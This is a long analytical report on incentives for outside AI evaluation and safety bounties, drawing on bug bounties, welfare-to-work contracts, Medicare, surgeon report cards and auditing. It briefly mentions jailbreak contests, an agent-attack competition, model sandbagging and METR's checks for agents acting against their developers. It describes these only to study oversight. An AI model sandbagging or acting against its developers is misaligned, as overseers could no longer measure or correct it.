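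A safety bounty with a narrow list of hazards may put off good testers even if it pays well. But a wide list lets them choose the hazards they find easiest, which may not be the ones the sponsor worries about.

Hunters also have good reason to move on to newer programmes. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations. Weekly finds typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch, then fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme gets about a third as many finds in week 16 as in week 1, and about a fifth as many after a year. Some programmes didn't fit the curve, such as Twitter's, which received bugs at a nearly constant rate.

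Later bugs earned more on average, but not enough to keep hunters interested. Maillart and colleagues estimated the expected payoff from reaching a hunter's *k*th bug as

*U*ₖ = *P*ₖ × *R*ₖ

*P*ₖ is how often hunters reach their *k*th bug, and *R*ₖ is their total reward by then. Within a single programme, *P*ₖ fell as *k*^−1.85 while *R*ₖ rose as *k*^1.40, so their product, the payoff, fell as *k*^−0.45. By the tenth bug it was about a third of what it had been at the first. When the researchers counted a hunter's bugs across all programmes, the exponents were −1.05 and 1.24, and the payoff rose slowly, as *k*^0.19. A hunter therefore did better by starting on a new programme than by continuing with an old one. The calculation doesn't account for the hunter's time, which the data didn't record.

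Maillart and colleagues also found that each new programme was associated with a drop of just over one report a month at existing ones. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, questioned this result because a platform already receiving many reports may attract new sponsors. They tried to correct for this using HackerOne's own records from 2014 to 2020, and found no significant effect. They did find that older programmes received fewer reports. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median was four. But the abstract of a thesis version, also called *Hacking for Good*, reports the opposite on both questions, so these estimates seem sensitive to how the analysis is done.

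If AI testers behave similarly, a bounty on a new model will get most of its attention in the first few weeks, and a hazard where nobody finds a failure early may get little attention after that. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new bug hunters rather than trying to keep existing ones, because each hunter has different skills and soon runs out of bugs those skills can find. They also suggest directing hunters to major updates. An AI developer could do this with each new version of a model, but testers would probably neglect older versions that people still use.

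### Whether larger rewards attract specialists

Bug hunters' accounts only partly support the usual reply to complaints about trivial bugs, which is that sponsors can pay more for serious ones. In theory, a large enough prize should persuade specialists to spend months on a hard target. Of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, three specialised in severe bugs and cared mainly about the top rewards. Three others looked at what programmes paid for minor and moderate bugs, because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one.

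Sridhar and Ng estimated that the supply of valid bug reports has a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, meaning that a 10% increase in bounties would bring in only 1% to 2% more reports. They thought the true figure was probably higher, because their data didn't include how severe each bug was. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners care least about pay because they want experience, while the best hunters respond to it more because they have more options. The top 7% of hunters submitted nearly 40% of valid reports.

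Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised its main bounty programme's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive targets rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. They calculated elasticities from what Google paid per bug, not the advertised maximum.

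| Kind of bug | Increase per month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Bugs in the most sensitive targets | About 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Bugs of high or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |

The overall figure is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but reports about the most sensitive targets rose tenfold, from one every three months to more than three a month. The confidence interval is wide because there were only about 6 bugs before the change and 20 after it.

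The rise seems to have come from a few skilled people. Existing hunters found more bugs in the most sensitive targets than before, so the money probably redirected some of their effort. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report bugs they come across by chance, while a smaller number of professionals respond to higher rewards. Some of these professionals may have left other companies' programmes, in which case part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense.

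Google's reviewers graded how sensitive the target was separately from how harmful the attack was. Higher rewards increased reports of severe attacks about as little as they increased bug reports in general. Hunters went to the targets whose rewards rose most, but there is little sign of a broader shift towards severe bugs.

There are other reasons to be careful with the figure of 7.24. Google redefined its top category when it raised the rewards, so part of the increase may reflect how reviewers labelled bugs. The average payment per bug also rose by 76% in two Google programmes whose advertised rewards stayed roughly constant, so this average can rise substantially for reasons other than higher rewards. Google also launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted attention of its own. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud bugs, the increase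 in total reports disappeared, but the increase for the most sensitive targets remained.

I would expect — no sponsor can assume — 

that tripling the top prize would draw AI testers in the same way. What matters is how the prize compares with the odds and the time needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester has a 50% chance of finding an easy flaw worth $2,000 in four hours, and a 5% chance of finding a hard one worth $25,000 in 100 hours. The easy flaw pays $250 an hour on average and the hard one $12.50. The prize for the hard flaw would have to be $500,000 to pay equally well. Testers who enjoy the challenge or want to learn may accept less, and Akgul and colleagues found that hunters valued learning almost as much as money.

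### Bounties and contests for AI models

AI developers have mostly offered large prizes for a few well-defined failures. OpenAI's $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, described earlier, is typical. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a safeguard that blocked questions about chemical weapons. By the company's account, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour, but nearly all participants earned nothing.

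Anthropic had earlier offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguard. It reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying and that nobody found a single attack that worked on all ten test questions. Those failed attempts gave Anthropic evidence that the safeguard was strong, even though the bounty was for breaking it.

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn a bounty, they had to convince a panel representing the developer that the model's public documentation needed to say more about its purpose, abilities or hazards. A single bad answer usually wouldn't show that, so the rule favoured testers who could demonstrate a pattern.

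Under all these rules, a judge must be able to recognise the failure. A judge can see whether a jailbreak produced the forbidden answer, although experts may have to check whether the answer is correct. Sandbagging is much harder to judge, because even a contracted evaluator with deeper access may be unable to show that a model is hiding an ability. Bounties are therefore likely to concentrate testers on misuse, where success is easier to see, and to leave out some of the hardest questions about a model's behaviour.

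### Variants and duplicates

Once a tester has found one flaw, the easiest way to earn a second bounty is often to reuse it. Four bounty hunters told Akgul and colleagues that they could reproduce bugs from published reports in other companies' programmes. Attacks on AI can be reused too. In a contest that the company Gray Swan ran in 2025, testers made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers found that successful attacks often worked on other models and tasks, so the number of successes in a contest like this is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the testers found.

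Software companies limit the problem by paying once for each underlying fault. Google's engineers, for example, merge reports that they trace to the same cause. This is harder with a language model, because two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same gap in its training, and there is no faulty line of code to confirm it. A sponsor that pays for each successful prompt encourages testers to reword prompts that already work. Paying only for the first universal jailbreak avoids this, but a second tester who finds a different one gets nothing.

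Paying only the first finder also wastes work. If five equally skilled testers each spend 100 hours finding the same flaw for a $25,000 bounty, each can expect $5,000, and the sponsor gets one finding for 500 hours of labour. Some hunters told Akgul and colleagues that duplicates were mainly a problem with easy bugs, which suggests that competition might push testers towards harder ones. But testers could also duplicate each other's work on hard bugs if a large prize draws many specialists. The sponsor could pay everyone who reports the flaw, but friends would then have a reason to share a discovery and submit it separately.

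### AI-written reports and the end of cURL's bounty

A bounty also attracts people who hope to be paid for little work, and AI has made this easier. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 because it received so many worthless AI-written reports. LWN, an open-source software news site, described a talk in which cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, listed what he had tried first. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. He also complained that reporters labelled everything critical in the hope of a large payment, so severity tiers can encourage exaggeration, as difficulty scores can.

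Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the bounty ended. Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* put the rate at a little over double that of 2025. By late May it was four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one report a day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). But the reports had become much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summarises Stenberg as saying that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%.

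Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), said the reports improved after the bounty ended because the tools had improved, and that the project had changed nothing. Because the tools changed so soon after the bounty ended, cURL's experience can't show how much of the earlier junk the bounty caused. It does show that a well-known project can receive far more reports than it can comfortably handle without paying for any of them.

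The main burden is now checking reports that are mostly accurate but unimportant. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on Stenberg's blog, describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards. The same blog credits the scanner with finding one of cURL's worst flaws in a long time, but someone still had to read all 45 long reports.

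An AI developer that runs a safety bounty could face the same problem, with testers using AI to generate thousands of working but trivial jailbreaks. The developer could ask for a small deposit with each report and refund it if the report is valid, but this would also discourage some beginners. Cheap AI searching may also make the older elasticity estimates out of date. Wang and colleagues studied human effort in 2023 and 2024, whereas by autumn 2026 every recent report to cURL had involved AI to some extent. If a search costs a tester a few dollars, a modest increase in the bounty might bring in many more reports than it used to.

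### Paying for searches that find nothing

Better tools don't eliminate unpaid searching on hard targets. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that weeks could pass without a find, and called this depressing. Five said the uncertainty kept them from hunting bugs full-time. Seven thought pay should reflect effort as well as results.

The work a bounty doesn't pay for may be some of the most informative for an AI developer. A specialist who spends 100 hours trying and failing to break a biological safeguard has learned something about its strength, but a bounty gives them no reason to write down what they tried. Without that record, the developer can't tell whether a month without reports means that the safeguard is strong or that testers were working on something else.

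Some sponsors pay for part of the search. Sridhar and Ng report that Google paid established hunters a retainer for regular participation, plus bonuses for what they found, and that one leading hunter found this attractive. Google has also given grants to top researchers. Wang and colleagues left bugs from these grants out of their analysis, so their results don't show whether grants or bounties produce more for the money. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which summarises an economic model of the market for undisclosed vulnerabilities, concludes that rewarding people for better discovery tools is a more efficient way for defenders to deplete attackers' stock of vulnerabilities.

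An AI developer could combine a retainer with a bounty. For example, it might pay a virologist $10,000 for 50 hours of testing and a written log of every approach, plus $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The retainer would let the virologist afford to test a target that will probably withstand the attempts, and the bounty would still reward breaking it. But the developer would have to choose whom to retain, so it would lose some of the main advantage of an open bounty, which is that a stranger with an unusual idea can try it without asking anyone.

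## Evidence from other fields on who takes the hard cases

Governments have paid employment services and health insurers more for hard cases, on a large scale, to stop them from favouring easy ones. The results suggest that this reduces selection on whatever is measured by the difficulty score used to set pay, but that providers then select on what the score leaves out, or inflate the score. Reputation and legal risk also affect who takes hard cases. Surgeons avoided some very ill patients once their patients' death rates were public, and financial auditors do more work for risky clients but also turn some away. AI evaluation has many of the same problems, but far fewer cases from which to estimate difficulty.

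### Britain's Work Programme

In June 2011 the British government began paying contractors to find work for the long-term unemployed. Contractors chose their own methods and earned most of their money only when someone found a job and kept it. Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2014), in *Support for All in the UK Work Programme*, estimated that roughly 10% of the payment was for taking a person on, 25% for getting them a job and 65% for keeping them in it.

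A contractor paid this way has a reason to concentrate on people who are nearly ready for work (creaming) and to neglect those who probably won't find a job (parking). To counter this, the government sorted people into nine payment groups, mainly by the benefit they received. A contractor could earn up to £3,810 for a young jobseeker and £13,720 for someone who had recently been on incapacity benefit.

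Contractors couldn't refuse anyone. The government randomly assigned each person to one of the two or three contractors in the area, and that contractor had to offer support for two years. Contractors could therefore be selective only by giving some people less help.

Interviews with contractors suggest that this happened. One subcontractor told Rees and colleagues that staff rated people green, amber or red on the first day. They saw green clients once or twice a week, while a red client might get a phone call once a month. These ratings were the contractors' own and didn't follow the government's payment groups. *The Work Programme*, an official evaluation by Kay and Marlow (2020), also reported that contractors varied their support by how ready people were for work, not by payment group.

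Contractors' spending plans show the same pattern. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) reviewed estimates from 20 contracts. Contractors had planned in their bids to spend an average of £1,360 on each new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose health limits their work. They later cut this to £630, less than the £870 they planned for each person in the largest group of ordinary jobseekers.

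Contractors spent less on the group that carried higher fees partly because they were paid only for success. Among people who had completed the programme, 11% of new ESA claimants had found lasting work, compared with 27% of jobseekers aged 25 and over. To earn the same average amount per person, a contractor would need a fee per job about 2.5 times as high for the ESA group. Contractors told the National Audit Office that, at actual success rates, ESA claimants brought in less money on average than jobseekers did. They also said they had made cuts because group sessions and less frequent contact suited some people who were far from ready to work.

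Even if contractors earned the same average income from each group of jobseekers, they wouldn't have an equal reason to help each group, because extra help earns them money only if it raises someone's chance of finding work. Suppose, with invented figures, that coaching costing £500 raises a healthy jobseeker's chance from 30% to 40%, and that the contractor earns £6,000 if they find a job. The coaching brings in £600 on average. If the same coaching raises a seriously ill person's chance from 3% to 6%, it brings in only £390 on average, less than it costs, even when the contractor earns £13,000 for a job. The contractor would coach the first person and not the second, despite the higher payment for the second.

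### Differences within the payment groups

The payment groups were also very broad. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, used a national household survey to find 528 people who would have fitted four of the main groups. They used personal characteristics to predict each person's chance of finding lasting work, then checked who had found it about a year later. Around 37% of the tenth with the best predicted chances had found lasting work, compared with less than 2% of the tenth with the worst.

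Nearly all of this variation was within the payment groups, and someone's group was almost useless for predicting whether they would find a job. For a contractor to earn as much on average from the bottom tenth as from the top tenth, the payment for the bottom tenth would have to be more than 18 times as high. The actual maximum payments differed by a factor of less than four.

Carter and Whitworth suggested replacing the groups with three new ones based on predicted chances. They preferred this to setting a price for each person because individual predictions would often be wrong. Their own model was far from precise, with just over 50 people in each tenth. Australia already used a detailed statistical profile to place jobseekers in four payment streams, but still had trouble with parking and providers gaming the system.

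The British minister responsible defended the payment groups as simple to run and not open to debate. This was an advantage, since a contractor can't easily exaggerate which benefit someone receives. But according to Policy Exchange's *Work 2.0* (2014), that simplicity also meant the government risked overpaying for people who needed little help and underfunding those who needed the most.

### Whether contractors parked people deliberately

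Rees and colleagues found that disabled people had lower job rates than other participants under all 40 of the programme's contracts, which is hard to explain by chance. But disabled people would probably have found fewer jobs even with equal help, and the researchers acknowledged that the data didn't prove parking. The results for lone parents don't fit a simple pattern of neglect, because older lone parents did somewhat better than other participants in their group.

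One provider denied parking anyone on purpose. It said some people had to get treatment for drug or alcohol problems before they could look for work, which might look like neglect to an outsider. Other interviewees described advisers who didn't know where to send people with complex problems. This kind of parking comes from inexperience, and paying more wouldn't necessarily fix it.

The government said there was no evidence that its payment groups were failing, although an evaluation it had commissioned concluded that contractors were creaming and parking. The government also rejected the National Audit Office's account of the facts. The auditors were cautious about the most striking statistic, that 46% of participants in a sample of case files had had no contact with their contractor for two months. The sample included people who had already left the programme.

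The government introduced the payment groups everywhere at once, so nobody can say how much parking there would have been with equal payments. The best available comparison is with earlier programmes, under which the National Audit Office estimated that about 12% of similar claimants found work. Under the Work Programme 11% did, which does not suggest an improvement, though the programmes differed in other ways and jobs were scarce in the Work Programme's early years.

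Kay and Marlow later made a better comparison, between people who became eligible just before and just after referrals ended in March 2017. They estimated that taking part added 46 days of employment over two years. But they could study only jobseekers aged 25 and over, so the programme's clearest success is with one of the easier groups.

### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, lets members choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer for each member, whatever care that member turns out to need. An insurer therefore profits from members whose care costs less than the payment, and can attract them by designing plans that appeal to healthy people. In 2004 the government began adjusting the payments using risk scores, which are based largely on members' diagnoses.

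In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011) analysed individual records from 1994 to 2006. They found that after the change, insurers selected less on the characteristics in the formula and more on those it left out. The members who joined private plans had higher risk scores than before, but cost significantly less than their scores predicted.

The simple acceptance model predicts this selection within scores, and Brown and colleagues identified a reason it can get worse as scores rise. Costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. Suppose that healthy members cost $2,000 to $4,000, with an average of $3,000, and that sick members cost $10,000 to $30,000, with an average of $20,000. If the government pays the average for each group, an insurer gains $1,000 by enrolling the cheapest healthy member and $10,000 by enrolling the cheapest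 sick member.

Medicare's overpayments rose after risk adjustment began, although the reform was meant to reduce them. One draft of the study put the overpayments at $23 billion in 2006, about 6% of Medicare spending, and another put them at $30 billion, or nearly 8%. Both drafts show a rise, but the amount evidently depends on the method of calculation.

The most severely ill members remained unprofitable. The blog Healthcare Economist explains that the formula mostly adds up a patient's conditions, but caring for someone with several illnesses at once costs more than the sum of caring for each illness alone. An AI difficulty score that added one point per hazard could fail in the same way. For example, testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack while hiding its intentions may cost much more than testing the two abilities separately.

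Insurers also recorded more illness. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2015) estimated that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. If payment is proportional to the score, an insurer that should receive $10,000 for a member receives an extra $600 to $1,600. Scores were highest where insurers and doctors were most closely integrated, probably because those insurers had more influence over what doctors wrote down.

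Some of the extra diagnoses may have been genuine. Traditional Medicare pays most providers without regard to diagnosis, so they have little financial reason to record every condition. But the government pays more whether or not the extra diagnoses are genuine, even though the patients are no sicker.

Selection and inflated scores need different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart in payment records because both produce members who cost less than their scores predict. The government could reduce selection by adding information to the formula, though this could also give insurers more entries to inflate.

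Geruso doesn't think Medicare should abandon risk adjustment. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015) quotes him as saying that it solves a real problem, because without it insurers would design plans only for low-cost members. He recommends giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. That seems sensible, but if the formula ignores a condition because doctors can easily exaggerate it, insurers again have a reason to avoid the people who really have it.

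### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. The report cards made a patient's death more damaging to the surgeon's reputation but didn't change the surgeon's fee for an operation. In the acceptance model, they raised *L*, the expected reputational loss.

Such report cards normally adjust for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see things the adjustment misses. Suppose the formula gives a frail patient a 10% chance of dying in surgery, while the surgeon thinks the chance is 20%. Operating would, on average, make the surgeon's record look worse. But if the patient has a 35% chance of dying without the operation, refusing is worse for the patient. Even a surgeon who trusts the formula may worry about bad luck. With 100 operations a year and a usual death rate of 2%, one more death raises the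 rate to 3%.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, used national records of Medicare patients at risk for heart surgery, not just those who had it, so their data included patients whom surgeons turned away. They found that the report cards led providers to select patients, but also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sicker ones. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

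This result is hard to interpret mainly because patients respond to report cards too. If very ill patients read the cards and go to the best hospitals, the other hospitals will treat fewer of them without refusing anyone. This better matching is one of the intended benefits of report cards. The decline in sicker patients' health suggests that matching isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how many patients surgeons refused.

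The comparison also depends on what would have happened in New York and Pennsylvania without the cards. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, but claimed this only for the short run. Surgeons might improve over several years, or the states might adjust better for how ill patients are.

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that a later study by Chen and Meinecke (2012), like the one by Dranove and colleagues, found both patient selection and better care when results were public. The blog concludes that report cards have neither effect unless the public can see them. If so, a client that keeps AI evaluators' error rates private would reduce the pressure to avoid hard cases, but would also give evaluators less reason to improve.

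### Financial auditors and risky clients

A financial auditor can turn down a risky client. If it accepts the client, it can do more work, charge a higher hourly rate, or both. Johnstone (2000), in *Client-Acceptance Decisions*, modelled audit partners as first evaluating the risks and then considering how to adapt to them.

*Auditors' Perceived Business Risk and Audit Fees* (Bell, Landsman and Shackelford, 2001) studied 422 audits using confidential data from a large international firm. The firm spent more hours on clients it considered risky, but didn't charge more per hour. For example, at $250 an hour, an ordinary audit that takes 1,000 hours would cost the client $250,000, and a riskier one that takes 1,300 hours would cost $325,000. The extra $75,000 pays for the extra 300 hours and includes no premium for the chance of a lawsuit.

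Bell and colleagues concluded that firms are compensated for risk through the additional hours. Those hours could be enough compensation if the work makes a lawsuit much less likely, or if each hour earns a good profit. Otherwise, the firm bears some of the risk without being paid for it.

Other studies also found that auditors do more work for risky clients. *Audit labor usage and fees under business risk auditing* covers 165 audits from 2002, in which staff at every level of seniority spent more hours on riskier clients. In an experiment summarised in the Journal of Accountancy, researchers gave 63 Canadian audit partners a description of a possible client, including whether the local business community respected its finance chief. The partners associated low integrity with higher risk, more evidence-gathering and higher fees. They had no money at stake, so their answers may differ somewhat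 from what they would do with a real client.

The price of risk can also change quickly. *The Association between Financial Reporting Risk and Audit Fees* (2010) found that the four largest audit firms charged more when a client's financial reports were riskier, and that the relationship grew stronger in 2002 and 2003, around the time the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened US auditing rules after a series of accounting scandals. The study covers total fees, so it doesn't show whether auditors raised their rates or worked more hours.

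But auditors don't always respond to risk by working more hours. *Audit firm portfolio management decisions* (Johnstone and Bedard, 2004) found that a large audit firm was dropping its riskier clients. *Risk management in client acceptance decisions*, discussed earlier, found that a higher planned rate made one firm less reluctant to accept some kinds of risk. This seems to conflict with Bell and colleagues' finding that risk didn't affect the hourly rate.

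One possible explanation is that Bell and colleagues could see only audits that the firm had carried out. If the firm had already turned away clients it considered too dangerous at its usual rate, the fees in the data would include no premium, and what the rejected clients would have had to pay would be unknown. The same problem would affect any study of AI evaluation fees that looked only at completed engagements.

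### Where weighted pay helped

The table compares how hard cases affect providers in the four fields.

| Field | What a hard case means for the provider | Can the provider refuse it? | Main sign of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work Programme | A higher payment, but only if the person finds work | No | Less help for people whom contractors rated as hard to place |
| Medicare Advantage | A higher payment for a higher risk score | Not openly, but plans can be designed to attract cheaper members | Members who cost less than their scores predict |
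| Heart surgery with report cards | No change in the fee, but a greater risk to the published record | Yes | Fewer bypasses for severely ill patients |
| Financial auditing | More paid hours, and sometimes a higher rate | Yes | Risky clients turned away or dropped |

Weighted pay seems to have worked best in auditing, where the auditor examines each client before agreeing a price and the fee covers the extra hours that harder clients take. In Medicare, it made patients with the listed illnesses more attractive to insurers. This helped those patients, but insurers shifted to selecting people by costs that the formula missed. Weighted pay had the least visible effect in the Work Programme, where the categories were crude and contractors earned little from people who didn't find work. These fields differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

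In AI evaluation, the Work Programme is most relevant to bounties, which also pay only for success. A larger prize for a hard target may not make up for the lower odds of winning it, whereas a fee that rises with difficulty pays for the work whatever the result.

The Medicare evidence is more relevant to those fees. Costs probably vary more among hard AI evaluations than among easy ones, just as they vary more among sick patients than among healthy ones. Routine sets of questions all cost about the same, while an investigation of possible deception could end in a week or take months. Evaluators would therefore have the most room to select among the cases with the highest scores.

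Making a difficulty score more detailed can also make it easier to manipulate. Contractors had little influence over a jobseeker's benefit type, but it was a poor guide to difficulty. Diagnoses are a better guide to medical costs, but the insurers' own doctors often supply them. A client paying for an AI evaluation could base the score on facts that the evaluator doesn't control, such as the number of hazards on the developer's list, but the score would then miss much of what makes a case hard.

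### Too few cases to estimate difficulty

A pricing formula has to be based on data from past cases. The Work Programme had 1.95 million referrals, and Medicare has records for many millions of people. Outside evaluators test perhaps a few dozen important models a year and usually keep their costs confidential.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the costs of individual cases in a category have a standard deviation σ, the estimated average cost from *n* cases has a standard error of

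σ / √*n*

Suppose σ is $150,000. The standard error is about $6,500 with 528 cases, the number in Carter and Whitworth's sample, and about $47,000 with 10 cases. If those 10 are spread evenly over four difficulty scores, it is about $95,000 for each score. If neighbouring scores differ in cost by only $100,000, the client could easily set a higher fee for the score whose cases cost less.

The past cases would also go out of date. A jobseeker with a back injury in 2014 probably needed much the same help as one in 2012. But an AI model released two years after another may have new tools and be better at recognising tests, so the cost of evaluating the older model may be a poor guide to the cost of evaluating the newer one.

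Evaluators could pool their cost records through someone they trust to keep them confidential. But if 20 organisations each contributed three cases a year, the pool would grow by only 60 annually, about a tenth of Carter and Whitworth's sample. The pool would also need cost estimates for refused cases, to avoid the distortion described earlier.

Several teams can examine the same model, whereas an employment service can't send the same jobseeker through two contractors from the same starting point. A client could therefore at least pay two evaluators to estimate the cost of a case independently, or compare what they spent on identical tests. Any large difference in cost would come from the evaluators, not the model.

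With so few cases, it may be better to price each one individually, as audit firms do. The client and evaluator could use a scoping study to agree on a number of hours. This is slow, but a client that commissions 10 evaluations a year has time to negotiate each one, which Medicare couldn't do for every patient. The client might also have to offer a premium for reputational risk, which hourly pay doesn't cover.

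Another method is to pay a provider more for each success as it gets further through its caseload. Carter and Whitworth list this among the methods tried or proposed for employment services. The provider will usually help the easiest people first, so the higher payments go to harder cases without anyone having to score their difficulty. In an AI engagement with 20 required tests, the client might pay $5,000 for each of the first 10 tests completed, $15,000 for each of the next five and $40,000 for each of the last five. An evaluator that skipped the five hardest tests would give up $200,000 of a possible $325,000. The client would have to check that the last tests were done properly, since an evaluator could otherwise collect the highest payments for superficial work.

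## Which AI models and hazards outside evaluators test

Outside evaluators test a small and uneven part of what AI developers release. Specialist organisations focus on biological, chemical and cyber dangers and on deception, mostly in models from a few American companies. Academics do much of the testing for everyday harms such as bias. Low fees could partly explain the gaps, but public records list almost no fees, and several other explanations fit at least as well.

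### Tests in developers' release documents

A company that releases a major model usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal to the developer and about 166 were not, or roughly two per card.

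The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' model cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This is to be expected, since funders who worry about AI look for evaluators who share their worries. The concentration also means that much of the field would probably change if a few funders changed their priorities.

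The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose. Some developers don't name their outside testers, so they may use more of them than their cards show. A count of evaluations is also a poor measure of effort. If a developer runs 20 automated tests and one outside team spends three weeks investigating the model, about 95% of the evaluations are internal, even though the outsiders may have done most of the human work.

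### Catastrophic and everyday harms

Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share non-public information with evaluators, the work focuses on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. Specialists such as FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test safeguards, but they often test a single system in isolation. Such tests can miss someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests spread across several accounts, which people have already done. Evaluators also tend to look at harm from a single use of a model, not from months of use. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of an AI company's safety culture.

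Even for the well-covered hazards, testing has weaknesses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for biological, chemical and cyber misuse: automated question sets and tasks, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which compare people who can use the model with a control group who can't. Uplift trials come closest to measuring the model's contribution to real-world risk, but they require recruiting and supervising people, which is hard to fit into a few days before a release. The paper calls the field methodologically immature and recommends that evaluators specify which kind of attacker a test is meant to represent. A model that adds little to what a trained virologist can do might still help a novice a great deal.

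Outside testing for loss of control, where AI agents act against their developers' wishes, has recently become much deeper. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever saw a model's written reasoning. But in a later pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR tested models used inside the companies and could read the models' reasoning. According to METR's announcement, reposted as Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR also reviewed non-public evidence about whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm within the company.

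*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on everyday harms. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 183 sources published afterwards, most of them by outsiders. It scores each from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 means no mention of the topic, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret it.

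Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62. These averages probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each topic and kept mainly peer-reviewed papers, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every topic it skipped. Even so, developers clearly report little. Only 12% of their reports covered data and moderation labour at all. Some also report less than they used to. For example, Meta's reports on its early Llama models scored 3 for bias, but its Llama 4 report scored 1. The ICML version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* raises the number of outside sources to 248 and reaches the same conclusions.

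Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers about why they test some harms and not others. One said companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies report nothing about the environment because it had become a touchy subject. Sensitive content got the most consistent attention, apparently because companies understand how a toxic chatbot damages their reputation and because sensitive content is easier to measure than most other harms.

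Neither study can show whether evaluators neglect bias more than bioweapons. Reuel and colleagues excluded reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute from their scores because those reports mostly cover hazards outside the seven topics. The system-card study doesn't count academic papers that appear after a model's release unless a later card cites them.

### Closed, open-weight and Chinese models

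Outsiders can usually test a model before its release only if the developer allows it. The table shows how this varies, based mainly on January 2026 findings by Brundage and colleagues.

| Developer | Outside safety testing before release | Other outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Ongoing relationships with private evaluators and government institutes | Both took part in METR's pilot on internal models |
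| Google DeepMind | Yes, with less public detail | Google took part in METR's pilot |
| Meta, Mistral and xAI | Varies | Meta took part in METR's pilot |
| Chinese developers | None that Brundage and colleagues knew of | The US government tested a DeepSeek model |

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test these models without an invitation. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a DeepSeek model this way. The model was competitive on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but did worse on tasks that CAISI had kept private and committed in advance to using. By contrast, Microsoft signed agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026 to have its most advanced models tested.

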